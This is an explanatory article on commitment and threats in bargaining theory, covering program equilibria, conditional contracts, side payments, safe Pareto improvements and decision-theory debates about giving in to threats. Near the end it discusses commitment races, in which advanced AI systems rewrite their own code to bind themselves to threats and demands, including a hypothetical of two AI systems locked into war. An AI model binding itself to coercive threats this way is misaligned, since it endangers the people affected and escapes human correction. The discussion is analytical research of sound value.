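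A simplified calculation shows how much each player demands. Suppose they are dividing ten dollars, a deal loses value at a rate of 10% a month, both players' commitments last equally long on average, and renewing a commitment is instant and free. While both are bound, each is equally likely to give way first, so on average each gets five dollars, minus the value lost by waiting. A player whose commitment has lapsed could renew it and return to this contest, so the other's offer must be worth at least that average. Each player offers exactly that amount and demands the rest.

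| Average life of a commitment | Each player demands | Each player offers | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $5.24 | $4.76 | 2 weeks |
| 10 months | $6.67 | $3.33 | 5 months |
| 40 months | $8.33 | $1.67 | 20 months |

The offer also equals each player's expected payoff at the start, discounted for the wait. Durable commitments therefore hurt both players on average, although one eventually gets the larger share. In the full model, too, commitments that decay faster lead to more equal terms. If the players differ, the one who is more patient, less risk-averse or more durably committed gets more on average.

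If every commitment lapses after one round and both players know who will make the next offer, only the player who receives the offer commits, and they agree without waiting. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* suggests that this case fits delegates who receive new instructions after each failed meeting. If either player might make the offer, as when uncommitted negotiators meet in *Tough negotiations*, both would want to commit.

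Suppose two players are dividing ten dollars, and a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today. The player who receives the first offer gets $5.26 if the players can commit again in every round, but $5.74 if they can commit only in the first. The proposer could refuse to meet the commitment and wait to receive an offer herself in the next round. If she can't commit in that round, waiting is worth $4.26 to her instead of $4.74, so the other player can demand 48 cents more.

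In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) extends his earlier one-round model, in which a player who backs down incurs a penalty that grows with how much she concedes. In each round, both players name their demands. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to hers or accepts what the other's demand leaves her. If both stick to their demands, they make new ones in the next round.

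Suppose backing down costs the first player *k*₁ dollars and the second *k*₂ dollars for every dollar conceded. A dollar in the next round is worth δ₁ to the first player today and δ₂ to the second. Dutta assumes that the players know each other well enough to abandon any plan that leaves both worse off than another they would follow in an identical situation. They then agree immediately, and the second player's share divided by the first player's lies between

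(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × *k*₂/(1 + *k*₁) and (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × (1 + *k*₂)/*k*₁.

As in the one-round model, a higher cost of backing down helps a player, but now patience does too. Suppose backing down costs each player one dollar per dollar conceded, with δ₁ = 0.95 and δ₂ = 0.9. The first player can then get from $5 to $8, compared with $3.33 to $6.67 if the two were equally patient. As both costs rise in the same proportion, her share approaches $6.67.

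Players who know each other less well may take several rounds to agree, starting with extreme demands and softening them. But the delay is limited. If a player expects a long delay, an impasse in the current round would hurt her, so she will concede more to avoid it. Her opponent could then get a concession immediately by lowering his demand slightly. Suppose both costs are one dollar per dollar conceded, both discount factors are 0.9, and the players ignore the details of demands they have already rejected. Then at most three rounds can pass without a deal.

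Past deals can also restrain demands. In Pei's repeated game, the last division becomes the fallback for the next period. A player who expects the other to commit to half could wait, avoid the cost of committing, and still get half. But if she were likely to wait, the other player would commit to taking everything, and conceding even once would set a precedent against her. This risk gives patient players a reason to keep committing to an equal share despite the cost.

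### When the option to commit helps both players

When players largely want the same outcome, the freedom to commit can be enough to secure it. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) let two players give up actions over as many rounds as they like, with a small deduction from their payoff each time. A player can also pass, or give up the right to make further commitments, with no deduction. When everyone who can still commit chooses not to, both players play the game with their remaining actions.

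One of their examples is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for both but risky for anyone who tries it alone:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 100, 100 | 20, 90 |
| **First player plays safe** | 90, 20 | 80, 80 |

Without commitments, both cooperating and both playing safe are equilibria. Suppose that making a commitment lowers a player's payoff by 1. If the first player expected both to play safe, she could commit to cooperating. The second player would then cooperate too, because that would give her 100 instead of 90, and the first player would get 99 instead of 80. Both players committing to play safe at the same moment is not an equilibrium either, because if one is going to commit, the other can wait and get 80 instead of 79. The only outcome left is 100 each, and the players can reach it without committing,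 since each knows that the other would have committed if she had expected less.

In larger games of this kind, both players might give up their best action for fear of an even worse outcome. The right to renounce further commitments prevents this. Once one player uses it, only the other can still commit, and that player has the power and the incentive to bring about the best remaining outcome.

These results hold only if the players do not randomise over their commitments. Dutta and Ishii give an example in which randomising leads to an outcome close to the inefficient one. The option to commit also does not help in every game. In another of their examples, the only equilibrium without commitments gives each player 8, and the option to commit adds an outcome in which each gets 6.

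In the ten-dollar game, the same rules exclude both the equal split and an impasse, as long as nobody randomises over commitments. If both players expected five dollars, either could pay a small cost to commit to insisting and get almost eight. That leaves the two unequal outcomes, and the rules favour neither player.

### A compulsory delay

If irrevocable promises cause a race, one remedy is to delay when they take effect. *Boomerang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a shared system that records when each player makes a promise and keeps it provisional for a fixed period. Before that period ends, the player submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. The decision can depend on what happens to promises that become final earlier, but not to those that become final later.

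The post's example is a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 points in a crash. Otherwise, the winner gains 10 and a driver who swerves loses 20. Promises stay provisional for one minute. Alice promises to go straight one second after the start, and Bob, who has not yet seen her promise, does the same a second later. If both promises were irrevocable, Alice and Bob would crash. Under the proposed rule, Bob can submit the decision "If Alice keeps her promise, I withdraw mine." Alice keeps her promise, so Bob's is withdrawn and he swerves.

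The decisions are sealed because players would otherwise race to show they had made up their minds. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the promise, which discourages leaks. Another rule lets the players use the delay to find a better deal. For example, Bob could offer to stop his car, admit defeat and pay Alice one point if she stops too. She would then get 11 points instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20.

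In the ten-dollar game, the rule would let the second player to commit get two dollars instead of nothing. If both players expected whoever committed second to take the two dollars, committing would be safe, and both would do it immediately. With an equal chance of being recorded first, each would get five dollars on average, and they would never reach an impasse. The first-mover advantage would remain, but it would go to whoever was faster or luckier.

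The second player might still refuse to withdraw, either hoping that the first will lose her nerve or trying to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The post argues that this is less likely than in ordinary Chicken, because everyone knows who was first and only the second player can base a decision on the other's. It also notes, however, that a player could get around the secrecy rule by announcing a decision and paying a trusted agent to submit it.

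A commenter on the post objected that a commitment works because the other player knows that nothing can change it, so a promise that its maker can withdraw is only a statement of intent. Alice, the commenter argued, would prefer to bind herself outside the system. A defender of the proposal replied that she would lose nothing by using the system, because her promise becomes final before Bob's and he cannot make her withdraw it. The delay is meant to help someone like Bob, who committed before hearing that he was too late.

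That reply works only if Bob has no other way to bind himself. If he has one, he can make an irrevocable promise elsewhere during the minute when Alice's is provisional, and show it to her. She would then do best to withdraw hers, so the delay would have lost her the advantage of being first. The post's author accepted that it may be too easy to commit outside the system, and that making those alternatives less attractive would need an extraordinary amount of cooperation. People can already bind themselves by making public pledges, signing contracts with third parties or, in the commenter's simplest example, arriving without enough money to pay.

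## What if one promise can depend on another?

When players of the ten-dollar game could only promise to insist or to yield, neither had a reason to settle for five dollars each. A conditional promise can give them one. Suppose each can promise to yield if the other has made this same promise, and to insist otherwise. If both make it, both yield and each gets five dollars. A player who does anything else faces an opponent who insists, so she gets at most two dollars. Neither gains by departing from the promise, so the equal split is an equilibrium.

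The promise has two parts, a commitment to yield to anyone who yields and a threat to insist against anyone else, and it needs both. Without the threat, the other player could insist and take eight dollars. If the player made only the threat, they could still insist against someone who had yielded.

The table shows what happens if both players choose at the same moment between this promise and the two unconditional ones.

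| | Second promises conditionally | Second promises to insist | Second promises to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First promises conditionally** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **First promises to insist** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **First promises to yield** | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

The conditional promise weakly dominates the promise to insist, because it pays five dollars more against an opponent who also makes the conditional promise and the same in every other case. If both players therefore rule out the promise to insist, the conditional promise is better than the promise to yield against either remaining promise, so both make it and split the money equally. But the unequal outcomes are still equilibria. A player who is certain that the other will promise to insist should promise to yield, because the conditional promise would leave her with nothing.

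The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have that danger. Defecting is always the better choice, so a player loses nothing by carrying out a threat to defect against anyone who has not made the same promise to cooperate. In Chicken, a player who carries out the threat gives up the payoff from conceding.

### Avoiding circular promises

Promises that depend on each other can be impossible to keep together, or can leave the outcome undecided. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, if one player of the ten-dollar game promises to do whatever the other does, and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. If both promise to match, two outcomes keep both promises, and the promises don't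 determine which one occurs.

Making a promise depend on the other player's action causes trouble because that action may itself depend on the promise. In 1971, Howard tried to avoid this circularity with an infinite hierarchy of promises, in which each level responds to the level below. Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler solution by making each promise depend on the other player's promise. A newspaper could apply this rule by accepting only advertisements that set a definite price in response to every other advertisement it accepts. It would reject the offer to undercut by $50, because two such offers would not set a definite price in response to each other.

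Hiring a representative can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple can each choose a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, both spouses can safely choose a flexible lawyer.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models conditional promises as computer programs. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. This avoids circularity because comparing texts does not require predicting what the other program will do. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing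 only their own program.

Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support the payoffs from any combination of strategies, random or not, that gives each player at least a certain minimum. That minimum is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. In the ten-dollar game it is two dollars, since a player can always yield to an insister. To support these payoffs, the players can all submit the same program, which contains everyone's part in the plan and a punishment for each player. If the texts match, the program carries out the plan. If one player's text differs, the others' programs carry out that player's punishment.

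Results of this kind are called folk theorems. The original ones concern players who meet repeatedly and sustain cooperation by threatening future punishment. Tennenholtz's programs achieve something similar in a single meeting.

In the ten-dollar game, the programs can support every division from 8–2 to 2–8, at least on average. For example, if the second player always yields and the first insists with probability 2/3, the first player gets an average of seven dollars and the second gets three.

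In other games, randomising separately is not enough. Kalai and colleagues discuss a game where two players who both fight get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. A coin toss to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. But if they randomise separately, with the same probability of fighting, each can expect at most 3.125, because they sometimes both fight or both give up.

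The commitment folk theorem lets promises include a joint lottery. For any game with two players and a finite number of actions, a single set of available promises can support every pair of average payoffs that a joint lottery could produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum they can guarantee themselves. A player can also make no promise and choose an action privately, in which case the other player's promise cannot depend on that action.

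The players can toss the coin themselves, without an outsider. Each can sign a contract and attach a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first player insists and the second yields. If the numbers differ, the players swap roles. A player who picks a number at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other picks. In the ten-dollar game, each would get five dollars on average.

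### Contracts that collide

These theorems show that almost any split is possible, including a fair one. The players will prefer different promises, and two promises that differ even slightly may trigger each other's punishments.

Suppose one contract gives the first player seven dollars on average and the second player three, while another does the reverse. Each contract commits its signer to insist unless the other player has signed the same one. If they sign different contracts, both insist and get nothing.

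| | Second signs the contract favouring her | Second signs the contract favouring him |
|---|---|---|
| **First signs the contract favouring her** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First signs the contract favouring him** | 0, 0 | 3, 7 |

This game has two equilibria in which both players sign the same contract and one in which they randomise. In the mixed equilibrium, each player signs the contract they prefer with probability 0.7 and expects $2.10, and they reach an impasse 58% of the time. Both do worse than in the ten-dollar game without promises, where each expects $3.20 and the risk of impasse is 36%.

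Talking beforehand can help. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of blank contracts. It is hard to imagine both signing the same contract without communicating, but people who can talk usually manage it. Even cheap talk helps, because once both expect to sign a particular contract, neither wants to sign another. Talking does not remove their disagreement over which contract to sign.

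Comparing texts exactly is also risky because two programs may differ by a comma and still mean the same thing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text. Such a program responds the same way to any two programs that act the same. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise does what the opponent's program does against it. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld compares the result to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

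Another remedy is to make disagreement cancel the promises instead of triggering a punishment. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained artificial agents to negotiate this way. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if every agent commits. Otherwise, all are free to act as they like. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments on several games that mix shared and conflicting interests, the agents earned more and learned faster than agents trained with the competing methods.

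In the ten-dollar game, if the players failed to agree, they would then return to the original game. If they expected its mixed equilibrium, they would accept only contracts that give each of them between $3.20 and $6.80. But a player who expected to win $8 without a contract would refuse all of these contracts.

### One conditional promise after another

The equal split also depends on timing. If the first player can commit before the second does, she has no reason to offer the conditional promise that leads to five dollars each. She can promise to insist and get eight dollars, and no conditional promise he makes afterwards can change hers.

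In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study irrevocable promises that can depend on the content of other players' promises. They have in mind smart contracts, which are publicly readable programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Their opening example is the letter in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose each side's spies could read the other's orders. If the enemy had already ordered an attack to be launched if the letter called for retaliation, the prime minister could not safely threaten to retaliate. If Britain could commit first, it could promise to attack unless the enemy gave up retaliation, in which case Britain would give it up too.

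A smaller example needs only one promise. The second player has a coin, which he can keep or give to the first player. She can then trigger a nuclear war that is catastrophic for both. Without promises, he keeps the coin, because he knows she would not start a war over it, and the payoffs are 0 for her and 1 for him. If she can bind herself to start the war unless he hands over the coin, he gives it to her, and the payoffs become 1 for her and 0 for him. If he could commit first, he would bind himself to keep the coin, and her threat would be useless because he could no longer give in to it.

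Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if letting the players make such promises, in any order, leaves the set of equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The coin game fails this test. So does the ten-dollar game, because whoever commits first gets eight dollars.

Checking for resilience is easy in some games and very hard in others. If two players take turns and see every earlier move, an algorithm can check efficiently by working backwards from the end and collecting the outcomes that the leader can force by threatening the follower with something he likes less. With three players who cannot see every move, the problem is NP-hard even when only one of them can commit, so no known method solves every case quickly. When the number of players is unlimited, the problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory,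 however long it takes.

The distinction matters for contracts that people might use. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two designs for an escrow service, which holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one design, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides leave a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the item against the fingerprint, and the buyer loses his deposit if his claim was false.

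Suppose the price is $10, the item is worth $15 to the buyer, and the deposit is $3. The seller commits to withholding the item unless the buyer first commits to disputing its delivery. If the buyer refuses, he gets his money back and gains nothing. If he obeys, he receives the item but loses his deposit, which still leaves him $2 better off. The seller gets $10 with or without the false dispute, so only a seller who wants to hurt the buyer would do this. The attack also works only if the buyer can bind himself, because he files the dispute after the seller has delivered.

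The other design relies on an outside judge who occasionally makes mistakes. A false dispute could therefore cost the seller money, and she has no reason to force one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is resilient.

With more than two players, someone may be able to threaten the person making a threat. In this example, based on one of theirs, Alice decides whether Bob or Carol will choose the outcome. The points show each person's order of preference.

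| Outcome | Who can choose it | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Carol | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| X | Carol | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | Bob | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | Bob | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Without promises, Alice lets Bob choose, and he picks Y. If Alice can commit before Bob, she threatens to hand the choice to Carol unless he commits to Z. Carol would pick X, which is Bob's worst outcome, so he commits to Z. But if Carol can commit before both of them, she can promise to pick W if Alice makes that threat. Bob prefers W to Z, so he would refuse to commit to Z, and Alice would end up with 1 instead of 2. She therefore makes no threat, and Bob picks Y. Carol cannot help if she commits last, because Bob has already made his promise, knowing that she would pick X if he refused.

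The order in which players commit can also determine whether they miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, the first player moves left or right and the second then replies. If she moves left, his reply gives either 1 to her and 4 to him or 3 to each. If she moves right, it gives either 0 to each or 2 to each. If she does not commit first, he can commit to replies that leave her a choice between 1 and 0. To avoid this, she commits to moving right, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. A different order would have prevented this, but Arieli and colleagues also construct a four-player game in which no order prevents such outcomes for all possible payoffs.

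### Promises to pay

A player can also influence others by promising them money. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will pay each other to avoid waste. If an action harms one person less than it benefits another, the person who benefits could pay the other enough to leave both better off.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this can fail when both players make their offers simultaneously. In their model, each player first makes binding offers of payment, which can depend on what both players do. Everyone sees the offers before the game begins.

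In one example, two people can each pay 5 to contribute to a shared project. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gains 2, but either would gain 4 by leaving the other to contribute alone, so neither contributes. If each promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, both would be willing to contribute. But one of them can do better by instead promising to pay the other slightly more than 1 for each contribution, whichever of them makes it. The other person then contributes alone, and the one who changed their promise gains almost 3 instead of 2. Their total gain falls from 4 to 3.

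Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most she could secure if she were the only one who could make offers. Any equilibrium in definite offers must give each player at least her solo payoff. Whatever the other player offers, she can cancel it by promising to pay the same amounts back, and then add the offer she would have made alone. In this example each player's solo payoff is 3, but only 4 is available in total, so there is no equilibrium in definite offers.

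The conflict is greater in the ten-dollar game. The first player can promise to pay the second three dollars if she yields. This binds her to insist, just as a three-dollar penalty does, and so earns her eight dollars. She cannot get more, because he can always secure two. Each player's solo payoff is therefore eight dollars, and paying both would take $16 when only ten is available. No pair of definite offers is an equilibrium, so in any equilibrium at least one player must choose offers at random.

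Promised payments sometimes help. If two players get 2 each from one matching choice and 1 each from another, only the better outcome survives when they can make offers. But Jackson and Wilkie also give an example in which offers eliminate an efficient equilibrium. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that letting two players take turns making offers preserves, in one sense, more of the efficient equilibria than having them make offers simultaneously.

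Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give a Chicken example in which one player's offer to pay the other lowers their total payoff. The total is highest, at 3, when the first player swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. But the first player can promise to pay the second 20 if that happens. Going straight is then better for her whatever he does, so he swerves, and she gets 2 while he gets 0.

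Their solution is to limit how much anyone can promise at once. In each round, every player can promise a small additional payment for each possible outcome, up to a fixed limit. The payment can go to another player or to nobody. Everyone sees the promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with all the promises made so far.

For example, suppose two players each choose A or B. They get nothing if both choose A, and each loses 2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first gains 10 and the second loses 3. Without payments, the second player always chooses A, so the first does too. With a limit of 1 per round, the first player can promise the second another 1 for choosing B together in each of six rounds. The payoffs from B then change as follows:

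| Rounds completed | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

If either player departs from the plan, both players stop making promises and choose A. A player who expects the other to choose A would lose 2 by choosing B, and a single promise of at most 1 is too small to make B worthwhile. The threat to return to A therefore remains credible after every round, and both players prefer to complete the plan.

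Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the largest possible total that gives every player more than she gets in an equilibrium of the original game. So in the ten-dollar game, the threat of returning to the mixed equilibrium can support any division that gives each player more than $3.20. If the limit is ten cents, neither player can bind herself to insist in a single round, because that takes a promise of more than two dollars. The other player can vote to stop after the first attempt.

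The procedure does not determine how the players divide the gain, and it cannot improve on an expected outcome of eight dollars for one player and two for the other. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gain, but a player who expects to win the original game would want a different one.

### Making the clash cheaper without settling who wins

It may be possible to help both players without asking either to give up hope of winning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, observe that under folk theorems, players can still argue about what would have happened otherwise. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will think a coin toss is an improvement. A driver who has doubts may still claim to expect a win in order to get better terms.

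A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this argument. The players jointly commit to replacing their game with another that has the same strategic structure but gives both at least as much in every corresponding outcome, and more in some. They can agree to the change without agreeing on who would win.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra action, conceding. He would never choose it, because swerving always gives him a higher payoff.

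| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding produces a total of 8, while the best total from the other actions is 6. The players can use the difference by agreeing to settle the contest with words that have no effect of their own. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", they reveal the words together, and their joint commitment turns each pair of words into actions and payments. The new payoffs are:

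| | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **First writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **First writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", the second player concedes, so she gets 8 and he gets nothing, and she pays him 3. If only he writes "dare", he still concedes, but she pays him 5. If both write "swerve", she pays him 4. If both write "dare", a lottery has them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, and each loses 2 on average.

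Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is unchanged. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6 in both games, but each player's expected payoff rises from about 2.67 in the old game to about 3.83 in the new one.

A safe improvement keeps some risk of a crash. If the players instead reduced the loss in a crash from 9 to 0 and left the other payoffs alone, each would dare with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium and expect a payoff of only 1.67. The safe improvement prevents this by changing all the payoffs in proportion.

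*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) sets out the two assumptions the method relies on. The first is that players behave as if strictly dominated actions, such as conceding, did not exist. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. Both assumptions are plausible for players who care only about payoffs, but the second may fail if the names affect what players expect, as with Schelling's focal points.

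Payments between the players cannot produce a safe improvement in the ten-dollar game. Every outcome except an impasse already gives them ten dollars in total, so raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. Those outcomes must stay as they are, and improving only the impasse would change the players' incentives to insist.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this with an outside bettor. The players agree to write down "insist" or "yield". If both write "insist", they carry out one of the outcomes worth ten dollars but give all of it to the bettor, so each still gets nothing. In every other case, they get their usual payoffs. The bettor pays in advance for this chance to win ten dollars.

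A bettor who expects the players to use the mixed equilibrium puts the chance that both write "insist" at 36% and values the bet at $3.60. If the bettor pays that amount and the players split it equally, each gets an extra $1.80 whatever happens, which raises each player's expected payoff from $3.20 to $5.00. The winner of an unequal outcome gets $9.80 and the loser gets $3.80.

The players must not learn anything from the price that would change how they play, so a third party can keep it secret until they have finished. They must also make no other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make an impasse more likely and so raise the price. For the same reason, the bettor must have no way to influence the players.

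Choosing a safe improvement can become another bargaining problem. The players could divide the $3.60 in many ways, and each might hold out for more than half. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes safe improvements more common and more valuable. They also find that it tends to make agreeing on one harder, because the players can use payments to shift the gains between them.

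## Should a rational player give way to whoever committed first?

Suppose the first player of the ten-dollar game has bound herself to insist on keeping eight dollars, and the second player knows it. They will never meet again, and nobody else will learn what he does. Yielding is his best reply, since two dollars is better than nothing. But she bound herself only because she expected him to reason this way. If she had expected him to refuse, she would have had nothing to gain by binding herself. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this gives him a reason to refuse now.

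In most real disputes, he would have a simpler reason to refuse, which is that giving in to a threat encourages other people to make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* offers this as a possible explanation for the common intuition against giving in. A player who expects to meet more opponents can sacrifice two dollars today to protect a reputation that is worth more. Both sides of the disagreement can accept this, but they differ over what to do when there is no reputation to protect.

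### Choosing acts and choosing policies

On the standard view, a rational player should yield to whoever committed first. The usual formal version of this view is *causal decision theory*, under which a player chooses the act with the best effects and treats everything the act cannot change as fixed. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* likewise concludes that a self-interested responder in the ultimatum game would accept any offer. Under the main rival theory, *evidential decision theory*, a player judges an act by what it would be evidence for. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, points out that this theory leads to the same answer, because once the responder has seen an offer of one dollar, refusing it is no longer evidence that he will get a better one.

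Yudkowsky argues instead that a player should choose a policy, meaning a rule for answering every possible offer. Suppose offers are in whole dollars and the proposer can predict the responder's rule perfectly, perhaps because the responder is a computer program and she can run a copy of it. If he judges each offer separately, he will accept one dollar, so she offers one. If his rule is to refuse anything below nine, and she takes that rule as given, she offers nine. He gets the same advantage as a responder who binds himself in advance, but without a contract or a penalty, because he would refuse a lower offer and she can predict that.

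In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit examined a difficulty with always ignoring threats. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One always carries out his threats and has a bomb, which he uses to make the other work for him. The other can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because threatening him would then achieve nothing. Parfit thought this change would be rational. But if the bomb's owner forgets that the other has changed and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut, the other will refuse and both will die. Parfit concluded that the refusal would be irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who would refuse.

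Defenders of policies do not separate the two questions this way. Replying to Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky described a player who follows the plan an earlier self would have wanted, and who denies that rationality ever meant doing what is best only in the situation that arose. Few arguments can settle this, because the two sides measure success differently. Yielding earns more once the demand has arrived, but a policy of refusing may earn more on average across all the situations a player might have faced. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on one version of the policy view for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he wrote that he thought the theory was wrong and described its difficulty in winning support among academic philosophers.

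In practice, the two views disagree less than this suggests. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, notes that a causal decision theorist can also adopt a policy of refusing if he gets the chance to bind himself before the demand and others will respond to his commitment. The two views therefore differ only for a player who never took that chance.

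A policy also has to influence the opponent, and a player can easily imagine an influence that does not exist. Suppose the players of the ten-dollar game choose simultaneously, and the first is sure that the second has predicted her choice. She might reason that if she insists, he will have predicted it and yielded, so she will get eight dollars, but if she yields, he will have predicted that and insisted, so she will get two. She therefore insists. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, observes that two drivers who both reason this way in Chicken will crash.

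Gibbard's diagnosis is that "if I am going to insist, he expects me to" can be true while "if I were to insist, he would expect me to" is false. He compares the mistake to an arithmetic one. Someone good at sums will receive prizes of $58 and $67 if she states the total correctly. She can be confident that whatever answer she reaches will be right, but she can't make the total $130 by deciding to write $130. Similarly, a policy of refusing protects a player only if the opponent would expect something different from a player without that policy. A program that the opponent can read may meet this condition, but a private resolution does not.

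### The race to commit before learning anything

If players yield to whoever committed first, each has a reason to commit before the others. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, developed this argument about advanced AI systems that could rewrite their own programs. He considers players who look only at the expected consequences of each act, regardless of how the present situation came about. Such players threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do.

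"First" here refers to how much a player knew about the others when she committed, not to clock time. A player who has already learned of a commitment will adapt to it, so there is an advantage in committing before finding out what the others have done, or even before thinking hard about what they might do. Refusing to look does not solve the problem. A driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold so that her opponent gains nothing by throwing away his steering wheel, but the blindfold also commits her to acting on what she already believed. If both drivers wear one and each believes the other will swerve, they crash.

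In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide, after a little thought, to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could possibly get. The two standards can easily conflict. Suppose two players divide ten dollars, but the second can't receive more than six. The Nash solution gives each player five dollars. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player $6.25 and the second $3.75, which is 62.5% of each player's maximum. If each player has adopted the standard that favours them, they demand $11.25 in total, and each sees the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet years later and are locked into war.

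The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which two AI systems could each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either had verified what the other had done.

Kokotajlo argues that even systems capable enough to foresee this might not wait. They would all gain by waiting, but each gains by committing sooner, while it knows less. He also thinks AI systems could bind themselves more easily than people can, by changing their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she had no way to bind herself to it. Kokotajlo said he was not certain that commitment races were a big problem, but he thought the stakes justified much more thought.

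### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky replied that players race to commit first only when others give in to early commitments, since otherwise nobody gains by rushing. He doubted that two highly capable players with common knowledge about each other would let whoever moved first take nine dollars out of ten, especially if the winner was the one who had thought less. He had felt the same doubt earlier about the claim that such players must both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

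Refusing every unfair demand would remove the reward for making one, but even a small disagreement about what is fair would leave both players with nothing. This would happen if one thought $5 was fair and the other thought $4.99 was. Yudkowsky suggested refusing unfair offers only some of the time, just often enough that the proposer does slightly worse on average than she would by being fair.

Suppose an equal split is fair and the proposer offers two dollars. If the responder accepts, she keeps eight. If he accepts with probability 5/8, she expects exactly five dollars, the same as from a fair offer, so he accepts with a probability just below that. In general, he accepts an offer of *q* dollars with a probability just under 5/(10 − *q*). Yudkowsky's own formula gets it slightly below by raising this fraction to the power 1.01, with these results:

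| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.991 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.983 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.977 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.971 | $0.55 |

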